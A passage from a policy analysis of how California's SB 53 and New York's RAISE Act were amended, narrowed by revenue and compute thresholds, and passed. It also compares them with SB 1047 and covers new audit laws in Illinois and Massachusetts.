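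- Large developers would need a yearly independent audit from 2030. The analysts chose the late date because few qualified AI auditors existed yet.

The amended text appeared on July 17. By then, SB 53 had become narrower by exempting low-revenue developers, but more demanding in most other respects.

### September 5: from $100 million to $500 million

The largest changes came at the end of the session. The Assembly adopted amendments on September 2 and again on September 5, and the second set was so substantial that the bill had to return to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on September 11. The committee's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* analysis (2025) listed the changes since July and explained them collectively as a way "to address opposition concerns".

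At the Assembly hearing, Wiener said he had worked intensively with stakeholders, including the governor's administration (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said at the same hearing that the last round of amendments came out of negotiations with both. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to tech industry lobbying. None of these accounts links a particular amendment to a particular party. The best evidence for who wanted what is a July letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups, whose requests can be compared with the September text.

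The trade groups had objected to the bill considering a developer's size at all, and had not asked for a higher revenue threshold. They argued that small companies could also build risky models, and gave DeepSeek as the example. They repeated the complaint in September, after the threshold had risen to $500 million. Judging by the written objections, "opposition concerns" is therefore a poor explanation for the increase. Someone may have asked for it in private, but neither Wiener nor the committee's analysts said who had proposed $500 million or why that amount was chosen.

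Wiener did defend having a revenue test when Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked him about dangerous actors with revenue below $500 million, who would be "under the radar". He replied that he did not want to put the same obligations on startups as on "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI", and that smaller companies would still have some duties. This is a stronger reason to treat a company with no sales differently from Google than to give the same relief to a company with $400 million in sales, which the July threshold would have covered in full.

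The increase exempted frontier developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million from the heaviest duties. Nobody at the hearing named a company in that range. For a growing company, the increase mostly delays those duties. A developer whose revenue doubles every year takes about two years and four months to grow from $100 million to $500 million.

### Two tiers

The September text also replaced the category of large developer with two, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which partly reversed the July exemption. The table shows how each version treated a developer that had trained a model above 10^26 operations.

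| Revenue in the preceding year | July 8 text | July 17 text | September 5 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million or less | All duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| More than $100 million, up to $500 million | All duties | All duties | Basic duties |
| More than $500 million | All duties | All duties | All duties |

The lowest-revenue developers therefore had more duties in September than in late July, because they gained the basic ones that the law now places on every frontier developer, such as incident reporting. The developers in the middle row kept those duties but no longer had to publish a frontier AI framework or faced civil penalties. The trade groups' September letter described the bill as covering models above the compute threshold only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue, which overlooks the basic duties.

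The September text also widened the top tier by adding the revenue of a developer's affiliates. The July 17 text had counted the revenue of "the person" who trained the model. On a plain reading, a giant company could have kept a frontier laboratory outside that earlier definition by running it as a separate subsidiary with little revenue of its own.

### September 5: models below the compute threshold

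The September text also introduced the term "frontier model" and applied most of the duties only to those models. This removed many models from the bill without removing any developers.

Suppose a large developer has one model above the threshold and releases another trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. The July 17 text would have required the developer to cover the second model in its safety protocol or explain publicly why the model could not pose a catastrophic risk, and to tell the attorney general if somebody stole the model's weights. The September text lets the developer leave the smaller model out without explanation and makes reporting incidents that involve it voluntary. The main exception is the whistleblower rules, which Wiener told the committee would still apply to smaller models.

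In July, the trade groups had complained that the bill never defined a frontier model and that developers had to justify leaving models out. They wanted a definition based on dangerous capabilities, but the September text used one based on compute. Developers no longer had to justify exclusions, whether or not the excluded models were safe. The state also lost information, because the July text would have required developers to say which of their smaller models they considered harmless, and why.

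### September 5: recommendations instead of regulations

The July version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation, starting in 2027. The privacy committee's analysts saw this as a way to keep the definition current as training became more efficient. The attorney general could have changed the metric as well as the threshold, for instance by switching to a test of capabilities.

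This power had limits. The definition always had to apply to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". If the attorney general found that poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general could only send the Legislature a proposal. Updates were also optional, since the text used the word "may", and the 10^26 definition stayed in force until a new regulation replaced it.

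The trade groups objected strongly, arguing that the attorney general's office lacked the expertise and that the Legislature should decide whom a law covers. They suggested that a yearly review by a legislative committee might keep the definition current more reliably than a power the attorney general could leave unused. The September text largely followed this suggestion. It removed the attorney general's power and required the Department of Technology to study the definitions every year and send recommendations to the Legislature. The Assembly floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), estimated that the department's work could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

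This amendment didn't remove any developer or model from the law's coverage when it passed. Its effect depends on how the technology develops. Under the July text, the attorney general could have lowered the threshold if a rich laboratory learned to build a leading model with 5 × 10^25 operations, or raised it if models at 10^26 turned out to be harmless. Now only a new statute can make either change, so developers gave up a possible benefit too. The July power would not have helped with a dangerous model from a small company, because the attorney general could not have brought that company under the law.

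### Changes in duties

Several of the best-known concessions reduced covered developers' obligations, or the consequences of not meeting them, without changing which developers were covered. The table compares these concessions with the trade groups' July letter, which responded to the July 8 text.

| Subject | July 17 text | September 5 text | What the trade groups had asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
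| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Nothing, since the committee added audits after the July 8 text |
| Highest civil penalty | $10 million, for repeated knowing violations that create serious danger | $1 million per violation | A focus on material failures |
| Time to correct a violation | 30 days for a first minor one | None | At least 60 days |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if someone dies or is hurt | Clearer triggers for reporting |
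| Risk assessments for models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state | Less detailed disclosure in general |
| False statements | Banned if material | Same, except for reasonable statements made in good faith | A ban on intentional or reckless statements only |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and some contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | No contractors in the definition of "employee" |

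Legislators removed the audits first. The digests on CalMatters' page show that the September 2 text had already dropped them, three days before the changes in coverage. Removing them weakened outside oversight, since an auditor would have checked whether a developer was following its own protocol, but it did not take any developer or model out of the bill.

The definition of a catastrophic risk is harder to classify, because it determines which harms count. Under the July text, the harm could arise from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and a model that only assisted in a cyberattack could qualify. The trade groups called this too broad. The September text required a single incident and added three exclusions much like ones the groups had requested, including the one for publicly available information. It also restricted the cyberattack item to attacks that a model carries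 out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a frontier model to write malware, launched the attack himself and did $2 billion of damage, the July definition would probably have covered the attack, but the cyberattack item in the final law would not.

The trade groups thanked Wiener for the changes he had made but remained opposed unless he made more. Anthropic, which had not been on the list of supporters in July, now supported the bill. It wrote to the committee that SB 53 "appropriately focuses on large companies" and spares smaller ones that are less likely to develop powerful models.

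### September 29: the signature

The committee approved the bill 12–1 on September 11. The Assembly passed it 59–7 the next day, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments 29–8 on September 13. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

SB 53 does some of what Newsom had asked for in his veto message. He had wanted rules based on evidence, and Wiener built the bill on the report Newsom had commissioned. Newsom had also objected to strict standards for even the basic functions of large models, and SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. But the bill he signed kept the compute threshold, so his warning about a false sense of security, which the trade groups quoted against SB 53 in July, still applies to it.

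## June 2025 to March 2026: how New York replaced compute spending with revenue

New York's Legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, when California's SB 53 was still mainly a whistleblower bill. The New York bill, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, covered developers based on how much they had spent on compute. Governor Hochul insisted on replacing that test with California's revenue test before she would sign, and the amended version takes effect in January 2027.

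### What the Legislature passed

The text that both houses approved, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), recognized two kinds of frontier model:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million;
- a model made by distillation from a model of the first kind, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, usually on the larger model's output. The bill counted distillation only if the smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities".

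The bill placed all its duties on *large developers*, meaning anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Developers who did not meet both conditions had no duties under the bill.

The $100 million total made no difference to most developers, because training even one model of the first kind costs more than $100 million by definition. It mattered only to companies that had nothing but distilled models. A company whose only frontier model was a distilled one that cost $6 million was not a large developer. It would have needed 17 models at that price, for a total of $102 million, before the bill required anything of it.

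During the spring, the $5 million threshold moved from the definition of a large developer to the definition of a frontier model. In the bill Gounardes introduced in March, any model distilled from a frontier model was also a frontier model, however little it cost. A developer counted as large if it had $100 million in total spending and at least one frontier model that cost more than $5 million. The change freed large developers from duties on their cheapest distilled models. It made little difference to companies that only distilled models, since the law would cover them only if they met the $100 million total either way.

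Compute cost meant the cost of the final training run, at average published US cloud computing prices when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training". Failed runs and abandoned experiments didn't count. The March version would have made large developers report their total compute costs to the attorney general every year. The June version dropped that requirement, so the state would have had no regular way to check a developer's calculations.

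Like SB 1047, the bill would have covered fewer models of a given size as computation got cheaper. SB 1047 let an agency reset its compute thresholds, but the New York bill had no procedure for updating any of its numbers.

Observers expected the RAISE Act to cover few companies. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Bores about the March version for The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, put the number in the high single digits or perhaps low double digits. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, wrote in *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) that the passed version would probably cover OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and not many others.

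Covered companies would have faced stricter rules than SB 53's. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that a model committed on its own. "Deploy" covered using a model as well as releasing it, with exceptions for work such as developing and evaluating frontier models. A company that used an unreleased model to run part of its business would apparently have needed a safety protocol for it first.

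### Chapter amendments

A New York governor can't edit a bill, but she can negotiate changes to it through a *chapter amendment*. She signs the bill as the Legislature passed it, and in return legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill that changes it. (Each bill that becomes law is a numbered "chapter" of that year's laws, and the second bill amends that chapter.) The promise isn't legally binding, but according to MultiState no legislature has broken one. Hochul had used chapter amendments more than any governor before her, on roughly one bill in seven.

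She also had plenty of time, because New York's legislators by custom don't send the governor a bill until she asks for it. She then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act. The RAISE Act was pending for almost six months. On December 9, Hochul sent back a proposal that crossed out the whole text and replaced it with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The proposal removed the spending test, the distillation clause and the ban on unreasonably risky models. One person who had seen it summed it up as "Take it or leave it", Lapowsky (2025) reported in the news outlet Transformer.

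In ten days the sponsors won back several of their stricter duties, but not the spending test or the distillation clause. Hochul signed the bill on December 19. Its text still contained the old coverage test, the ban and fines of up to $30 million, although she and the legislative leaders had already agreed to repeal them.

Gounardes introduced the amending bill in the Senate on January 8, 2026. It repealed the entire signed article and replaced it with a new one. The Senate passed it 58–1 on January 28 and the Assembly followed on March 11, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Hochul signed it on March 27.

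The December text was due to take effect on March 19, the ninetieth day after it became law, but the amendment postponing it to 2027 came eight days later. Read literally, the two texts put a compute-spending test in force in New York for about a week, after both houses had voted to remove it.

Having two texts at once also confused people trying to explain the law. A summary in the National Law Review combined the new $500 million revenue test with the old definition of a frontier model (including the $100 million compute cost and the distilled models), which neither text did.

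### Old and new coverage

| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Any AI model | Foundation models only |
| Training operations | More than 10^26, except for distilled models | More than 10^26, without exception |
| Compute cost of the model | More than $100 million, or more than $5 million if distilled | Irrelevant |
| Who has duties | Large developers only | All frontier developers, with more for large ones |
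| Test for a large developer | A frontier model, and over $100 million spent in total on training such models | A frontier model, and over $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates |
| When coverage starts | After training a frontier model | On starting to train one |
| Company that buys all rights to a model | Becomes the large developer in the seller's place | No provision |
| Academic research | Exempt at any accredited college or university | Exempt at those in New York, and at Empire AI |

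The amendment changed which companies count as large developers, but whether it narrowed the group depends on the price of computation. The law firm Morrison Foerster told clients in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the amendment narrows the group. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* is more careful, saying that the old test would have captured a "different (and potentially broader)" set of companies. Four hypothetical developers illustrate how the comparison changes with the price of computation.

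### Four developers

Suppose that computation costs $1 per 10^18 operations, and that each developer offers its model to people in New York.

| Developer | Training operations | Compute cost | Revenue last year | Status under the June 2025 text | Status under the amended law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with one model | 2 × 10^26 | $200 million | $40 million | Large developer | Frontier developer |
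| Retailer with one model | 1.2 × 10^26 | $120 million | $30 billion | Large developer | Large frontier developer |
| Company that only distils | 6 × 10^24 | $6 million | $80 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| Private university in Massachusetts, for academic research | 1.5 × 10^26 | $150 million | $6 billion | Exempt | Large frontier developer |

The startup is no longer in the top tier, but the law still covers it. Under the June version, it would have had to write and publish a safety protocol, put safeguards in place, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A first violation could have cost it up to $10 million. The amended law gives it only the basic duties, with no civil penalty for ignoring them, until the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

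The retailer's status doesn't change at this price. But if the price of computation halves before the retailer starts training, the same model costs $60 million. The June version would then not have covered the retailer, while the amended law still imposes every duty on it. At 40 cents per 10^18 operations, the startup's model costs $80 million, so the June version would have imposed no duties on the startup either, while the amended law would still impose the basic ones. Hochul's amended law covers less than the sponsors' June version when computation is expensive, but can easily cover more when it is cheap.

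The retailer does benefit from the removal of the distillation clause. If it spent $8 million distilling its model into a compact version that is cheaper to run, the June text would have treated that version as a frontier model in its own right, with its own protocol, safeguards and incident reports. The amended law does not cover the compact version unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. MultiState gave OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples of the smaller, cheaper models that large developers often make by distillation.

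Neither version covers a company that has only distilled a few inexpensive models. Lapowsky reported that the sponsors' side had included the distillation clause so that a company like DeepSeek, which OpenAI has accused of training a model on ChatGPT's output, would have to follow New York's rules. One of her sources complained that Hochul's proposal "just let China off the hook". But the June text would have covered a company that relied on distillation only after it had spent more than $100 million on frontier models, and the main attraction of distillation is its low cost. A company spending $6 million on each model would have had full duties under the June text by its seventeenth model, and has none under the current text.

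The clause would also have been awkward to apply. A distiller would have needed to know whether the larger model had cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations, and that model's developer may never have published those figures. There could also have been disputes over whether the smaller model's capabilities were "similar".

The university goes from exempt to fully covered because the June text exempted academic research at accredited colleges and universities anywhere, while the amended law exempts it only at those in New York. The same project at Columbia or Cornell would be exempt under both versions. None of the people who explained the amendment gave a reason for this change. It may have little effect, since few universities could spend $150 million on one training run.

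### Reasons and objections

One of Hochul's two reasons for rewriting the bill was that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as she put it in her approval message (quoted in Berman and Oberfield (2025), *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). That may be a fair criticism of the duty to have "appropriate" safeguards, but it doesn't explain the change of threshold, since $100 million is as specific as $500 million.

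Her other reason, consistency with California, does explain the change. Her press release said that building on California's law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government did nothing. With the same thresholds in both states, a company that has worked out its status in California has mostly worked it out for New York. The trade association Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a step away from a patchwork of state rules. Bores had seen this argument work with an earlier bill, on who owns the inventions that employees make in their own time, which he copied exactly from a California law. In Labenz's interview, he said the technology industry supported that bill, even though it restricted companies, because it meant no additional work.

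Revenue is also easier to apply than compute cost. Companies already keep accounts of their revenue, and listed companies publish them, whereas compute cost under the June text was the developer's own estimate for a run that outsiders couldn't see. But the first test in both versions is whether a model used more than 10^26 operations, which can't be determined from revenue.

The sponsors' main objection was about companies with a lot of investment and few sales. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) noted that many AI developers raise millions or billions in venture capital and have little or no revenue. The startup in the table is that kind of company, and the governor's explanation doesn't address the objection. If a $200 million model is dangerous, it is dangerous even before its developer has customers. She could reply, as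 Wiener did in California, that startups shouldn't carry the same burden as Google, but a startup that can afford a $200 million training run can afford to write a safety protocol.

City & State New York also reported that the spending test would have covered companies in countries such as China, which generally have lower revenue. This objection is weaker. A Chinese developer that spent heavily on its own large model would have been a large developer under the June 2025 bill and might now owe only the basic duties. But Eden (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, points out that the state's attorney general has no practical way to get records or penalties from a developer with no presence in the United States. The change of threshold therefore has little practical effect on such a company. Chinese companies with revenue in the billions, such as Alibaba and Baidu, are still large frontier developers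 under the amended law if they train a model above the compute threshold.

Lapowsky's sources also said that copying California might achieve very little. The biggest developers already had to follow SB 53, so a duplicate law would mainly give a second attorney general the power to sue them. One source saw little difference between signing Hochul's version and vetoing the bill. The closer New York's test came to California's, the fewer additional developers its law could cover, so what it added had to come from the duties it imposed.

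### What New York kept

The sponsors concentrated on that in the last ten days of bargaining. Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, and the sponsors got it back down to 72 hours.

The amended law keeps the June text's reporting deadline but applies it to far fewer events. The June text would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, or a critical failure of its controls, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law, like California's, doesn't require a developer to report a theft that hurts nobody.

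The sponsors also got the new office in the Department of Financial Services, and fines for repeat violations that are three times California's maximum but a tenth of what the Legislature had voted for. Among the smaller changes of wording, a large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each risk, where Hochul's draft had used California's word, "approaches". New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors' press release, presents the office, the deadline and the higher fines as protections that California lacks. Bores told City & State New York that the deal had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

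Unlike California's law, New York's has no whistleblower protections. The sponsors, not Hochul, removed them before the June vote, along with yearly outside audits. Bores's office believed that the state's labor law covered most or all of the same conduct, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

One provision of the June bill that survived mostly intact limits the act to models with some connection to New York. This limit may help the law in court. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, judges can strike down state laws that interfere too much with business in other states. MultiState and the Future of Privacy Forum both think that stating the limit expressly gives New York's law a better chance against such a challenge than California's.

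New York also got a procedure for reconsidering its thresholds, which the June bill lacked. From January 1, 2028, the new office must report to the governor and the Legislature every year, including any changes to the act that it recommends. The office's power to write regulations probably doesn't extend to the thresholds, because the definitions are in the statute. It could require large developers to publish more about the models they distil, for example, but it would need the Legislature to amend the act to cover a company that has only distilled models.

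## Did narrow coverage make the laws passable?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later. Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to rewrite it on SB 53's model. One explanation is that the two signed laws put serious duties on very few companies, so few people had a reason to fight them. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, comes close to this view in calling SB 53 a better first step than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047.

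But a law can be narrow in whom it covers or in what it requires, and Reason mostly praises SB 53 for its narrow requirements. It likes that the law relies on disclosure and incident reports instead of technical requirements and approval before release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) also called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", and in the same sentence described its "very light-touch approach". SB 1047 was narrow only in its coverage, since it would have put heavy duties on a handful of developers.

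| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, or of costly fine-tuned versions | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | Same as SB 53 |
| Lighter duties | Operators of large computing clusters | Other developers of models above 10^26 operations | Nobody | Same as SB 53 |
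| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | No | No |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Final Senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 | Near-unanimous | 58–1 |
| Final Assembly vote | 48–16 | 59–7 | Passed | Passed |
| Governor | Vetoed | Signed | Signed, on condition that the Legislature replace it | Signed |

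### Legislators were not the obstacle

None of these bills came close to losing a floor vote. California's Senate gave SB 1047 final approval by 30–9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, and approved SB 53 by almost the same margin. It had first passed SB 1047 by 32–1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*, and the early whistleblower version of SB 53 by 37–0. The Assembly, however, supported SB 53 more strongly, giving it eleven more yes votes and nine fewer no votes than SB 1047.

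The concessions of September 2025 don't seem to have won SB 53 many votes. In July, the Assembly privacy committee voted 10–0 for a version with yearly audits and a revenue threshold of $100 million. In September, it voted 12–1 for a version with no audits and a threshold of $500 million, according to LegiScan. The committee didn't need the concessions to approve the bill, but some members may have voted yes in July because they expected more amendments, so the first vote doesn't prove that the stronger bill would have passed the full Assembly.

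New York's Legislature passed the RAISE Act before the bill had a revenue test. City & State New York (2025) reported "intense, last-minute lobbying" against the bill by technology companies with billionaire backers. The Senate vote was still nearly unanimous (Andrews, *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*).

The governors were much harder to persuade than the legislators, who had little prospect of overruling them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house in both states. In California that means 54 votes in the Assembly, where SB 1047 had received 48. In New York, the law firm Cozen O'Connor judged an override unlikely in its session summary, *NYS Legislative Session Concludes 2025* (2025), because the State Senate no longer had a supermajority. Enough senators had voted for the RAISE Act to override a veto, but voting for a bill is easier than voting to overrule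 a governor. If narrow coverage made the laws passable, then, it must have done so by making the bills acceptable to Newsom and Hochul, either directly or by quieting people they listened to.

### Who stopped objecting

The best evidence for this claim is how the positions of companies and investors changed between California's two bills.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Warmed to it after amendments | Supported |
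| OpenAI | Opposed | No registered position |
| Google and Meta | Opposed | No registered position |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Strongly opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | No registered position |

Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, had organized against SB 1047 with more than 130 startup founders. The Markup (2024) reported that they complained of "vague language" in a letter to lawmakers, and that Google warned California would become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. Neither Y Combinator nor the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was on the committee's list of opponents of SB 53. The revenue test may have made startup investors lose interest in the bill.

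The list is an imperfect record, though. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. A company can also leave public objections to its trade association. Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it further. A company's official position also does not always match the views of its staff. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported on a letter from employees of leading AI companies supporting SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed.

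Sponsors thought that sparing small companies would help. Gounardes said he deliberately designed the RAISE Act not to chill innovation among startups or academic researchers, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. SB 53's sponsors told legislators in a letter that the bill would "impose no burden on smaller companies", as quoted in the California Senate Rules Committee's (2025) analysis. That was an exaggeration, since a startup with a model above 10^26 operations has the basic duties. The same analysis quotes the Chamber of Progress's complaint that the bill's safety protocols would be a heavy administrative burden for startups. That was also an exaggeration, because the September text no longer required startups to have a safety protocol.

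Universities fit the explanation less well. Several prominent academics, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had criticized SB 1047 (Fortune, 2024), though others had supported it. The University of California supported SB 53 even though the bill didn't exempt universities. A more obvious reason for its support was CalCompute, a computing cluster that SB 53 directs the state to try to establish within the university. The bill also lets the university accept private donations for the cluster. Li went on to co-lead the group that wrote the California Report, the basis for SB 53. Newsom had therefore brought a critic into the process, which is a different way to reduce opposition than exempting people.

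Anthropic praised SB 53 for sparing smaller companies, but in its letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in part, it wrote more about the duties the bill would impose. It contrasted disclosure with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and wrote that the bill would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other leading developers already followed. It also worried that competition would push developers to cut back their safety programs unless all were required to maintain them. Whether or not startups are exempt, a company that already follows these practices can comply at little cost, and the law prevents its competitors from saving money by doing less.

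### SB 1047 was already narrow

SB 1047 is the main problem for the claim that narrow coverage made the laws passable. Its high cost thresholds meant it would have covered hardly any startups, but OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it, Fortune (2024) reported.

The two California bills differ less in coverage than is commonly assumed. To have full duties under SB 1047 but only basic ones under SB 53, a company would usually need to have spent more than $100 million training a single model and have annual revenue of $500 million or less. Such companies exist, but there can't be many. SB 53 also covers some models that SB 1047 would have excluded because they cost too little to train.

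SB 1047 was clearly broader in two respects. It covered expensive fine-tuned versions of large models, and it would have required operators of large computing clusters to check whether their customers planned to train a covered model. Operators would have faced penalties starting at $50,000. Cloud companies therefore had a reason to oppose SB 1047 even if they trained no models themselves, and SB 53 removed that reason.

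Startups could also have had good reasons to fight a bill that didn't regulate them. Many build their products on models that larger companies let anyone download. Under SB 1047, the original developer would usually have stayed responsible for such a model after others fine-tuned it. Developers might therefore have stopped releasing their models, which would have hurt startups far below every threshold. Reducing the duties of large developers solves this problem in a way that exempting small companies doesn't. SB 53 has no ban on release and much smaller penalties than SB 1047, so it gives large developers less reason to withhold their models.

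Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 covered only the largest models also counts against the claim that narrow coverage made the laws passable. If that was his real objection, narrow coverage contributed to the veto. Governors don't always give their real reasons, and Newsom later accepted the same compute threshold in SB 53, so he can't have considered narrow coverage reason enough for a veto. But nothing in the veto message suggests that he would have signed SB 1047 if it had covered fewer companies.

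The California Chamber of Commerce's shift is also hard to explain by narrow coverage. Its alert to legislators, *Vote “No” on SB 1047* (2024), called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and beyond repair. A year later, the Chamber took the milder position of opposing SB 53 unless it was amended. It disliked the revenue test, so the exemption for small companies can't have been what softened its opposition.

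### New York wanted the same test, more than a narrower one

Hochul insisted on a different coverage test, so coverage mattered to her. But she wanted the test to match California's, and the one she chose isn't always narrower than the one it replaced.

OpenAI and Anthropic also emphasized consistency when they supported the version Hochul had negotiated. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that both companies said having similar laws in two large state economies was good for policy overall. OpenAI still preferred a single federal standard. Matching definitions save a company the same work whether the laws cover ten companies or fifty.

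Other opponents paid little attention to how few companies the bill covered. In the New York State Senate press release on the signing, the bill's sponsors complained of "ferocious opposition from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists". Leading the Future, a super PAC that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, said it would oppose Bores in his campaign for Congress. Andrews quotes the group as calling the earlier version of the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws". That version already covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute.

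### Why the effect of coverage can't be isolated

There is no good test of whether narrow coverage made the laws passable, because no governor received two bills with the same duties but different coverage at about the same time. SB 53 lost its audit requirement in the same week that its revenue threshold rose. In New York, the agreement that removed the compute-cost test also removed the ban on unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

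The bills also differed widely in their penalties. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047 allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. The first RAISE Act had the same maximum fines, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million. A company certain to be covered by both California bills would still notice that difference when deciding whether to oppose one.

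Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 is the closest thing to a test of whether the duties affected passage, since the two bills had similar coverage and Governor Newsom decided on both. He vetoed SB 1047, which imposed heavy duties, and signed SB 53, which imposed light ones. This suggests that the duties mattered more than the coverage, but other circumstances had also changed. By September 2025, Newsom had commissioned a report on frontier AI policy and his administration had helped negotiate SB 53, so a veto would have been awkward.

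Narrow coverage probably helped a little. It gave sponsors an answer to critics who said the bills would crush startups, and it may explain why startup investors were much quieter about SB 53 than about SB 1047. But it wasn't enough to save SB 1047, and New York's Legislature passed the RAISE Act without a revenue test.

### Illinois adds audits

If the first laws had to be weak to pass, their narrow coverage might still have made stronger laws easier to pass later. Illinois offers the best evidence for this. On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note to clients). The House had passed the bill 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a technology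 news site.

Illinois kept the $500 million revenue threshold and combined it with a compute threshold. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the definitions in the three states nearly identical. So legislators added a substantial duty without covering many more companies, and they met almost no opposition on the floor.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a large frontier developer must have its compliance audited every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing their reports. Illinois also went further than California on whistleblowers. A developer's officers and directors must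 receive a summary of internal reports every quarter.

Narrow coverage probably made the audits more practical. California's analysts had worried about a shortage of qualified auditors, and the concern came up again in Illinois. Tech Jack Solutions reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued there that even 18 months was a tight schedule. But a few specialist firms could handle the ten audits a year required by a law that covers ten companies, while a law covering every company that builds AI products would need a whole profession of auditors.

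Sponsors also compromised on the details. Rewind 93.5, an Illinois radio station, reported that amendments made in response to Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Legislators delayed the audits from 2027 to 2028 and specified that private citizens could not sue under the law. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

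*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a fierce technology lobby against the bill that did not include Anthropic or OpenAI, two of the largest covered companies. (It also says that New York first passed a similar audit requirement and later removed it, but the sponsors had taken it out before the June 2025 vote, as MultiState reported.) When a law covers so few companies, the support or silence of two of them is a large part of the industry's response.

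There are other explanations for the easy passage. California and New York had already required the companies to write most of the documents that Illinois wanted. No leading AI developer has its headquarters in Illinois, so Pritzker had less to fear than Newsom from a threat to leave. And the audits mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework and makes the disclosures the law requires, so a developer with a modest framework could pass without making its models any safer.

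### Massachusetts tests a stronger duty

On July 24, 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that would require independent evaluators to assess the catastrophic risks of leading developers' frontier models at least once every 120 days. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that the evaluators would not be limited to the developer's own guidelines and that their findings would be public, although the state could not use them to halt development. The bill also includes a yearly compliance review similar to Illinois's, so a developer would have at least three risk evaluations and one compliance review a year, compared with one audit in Illinois.

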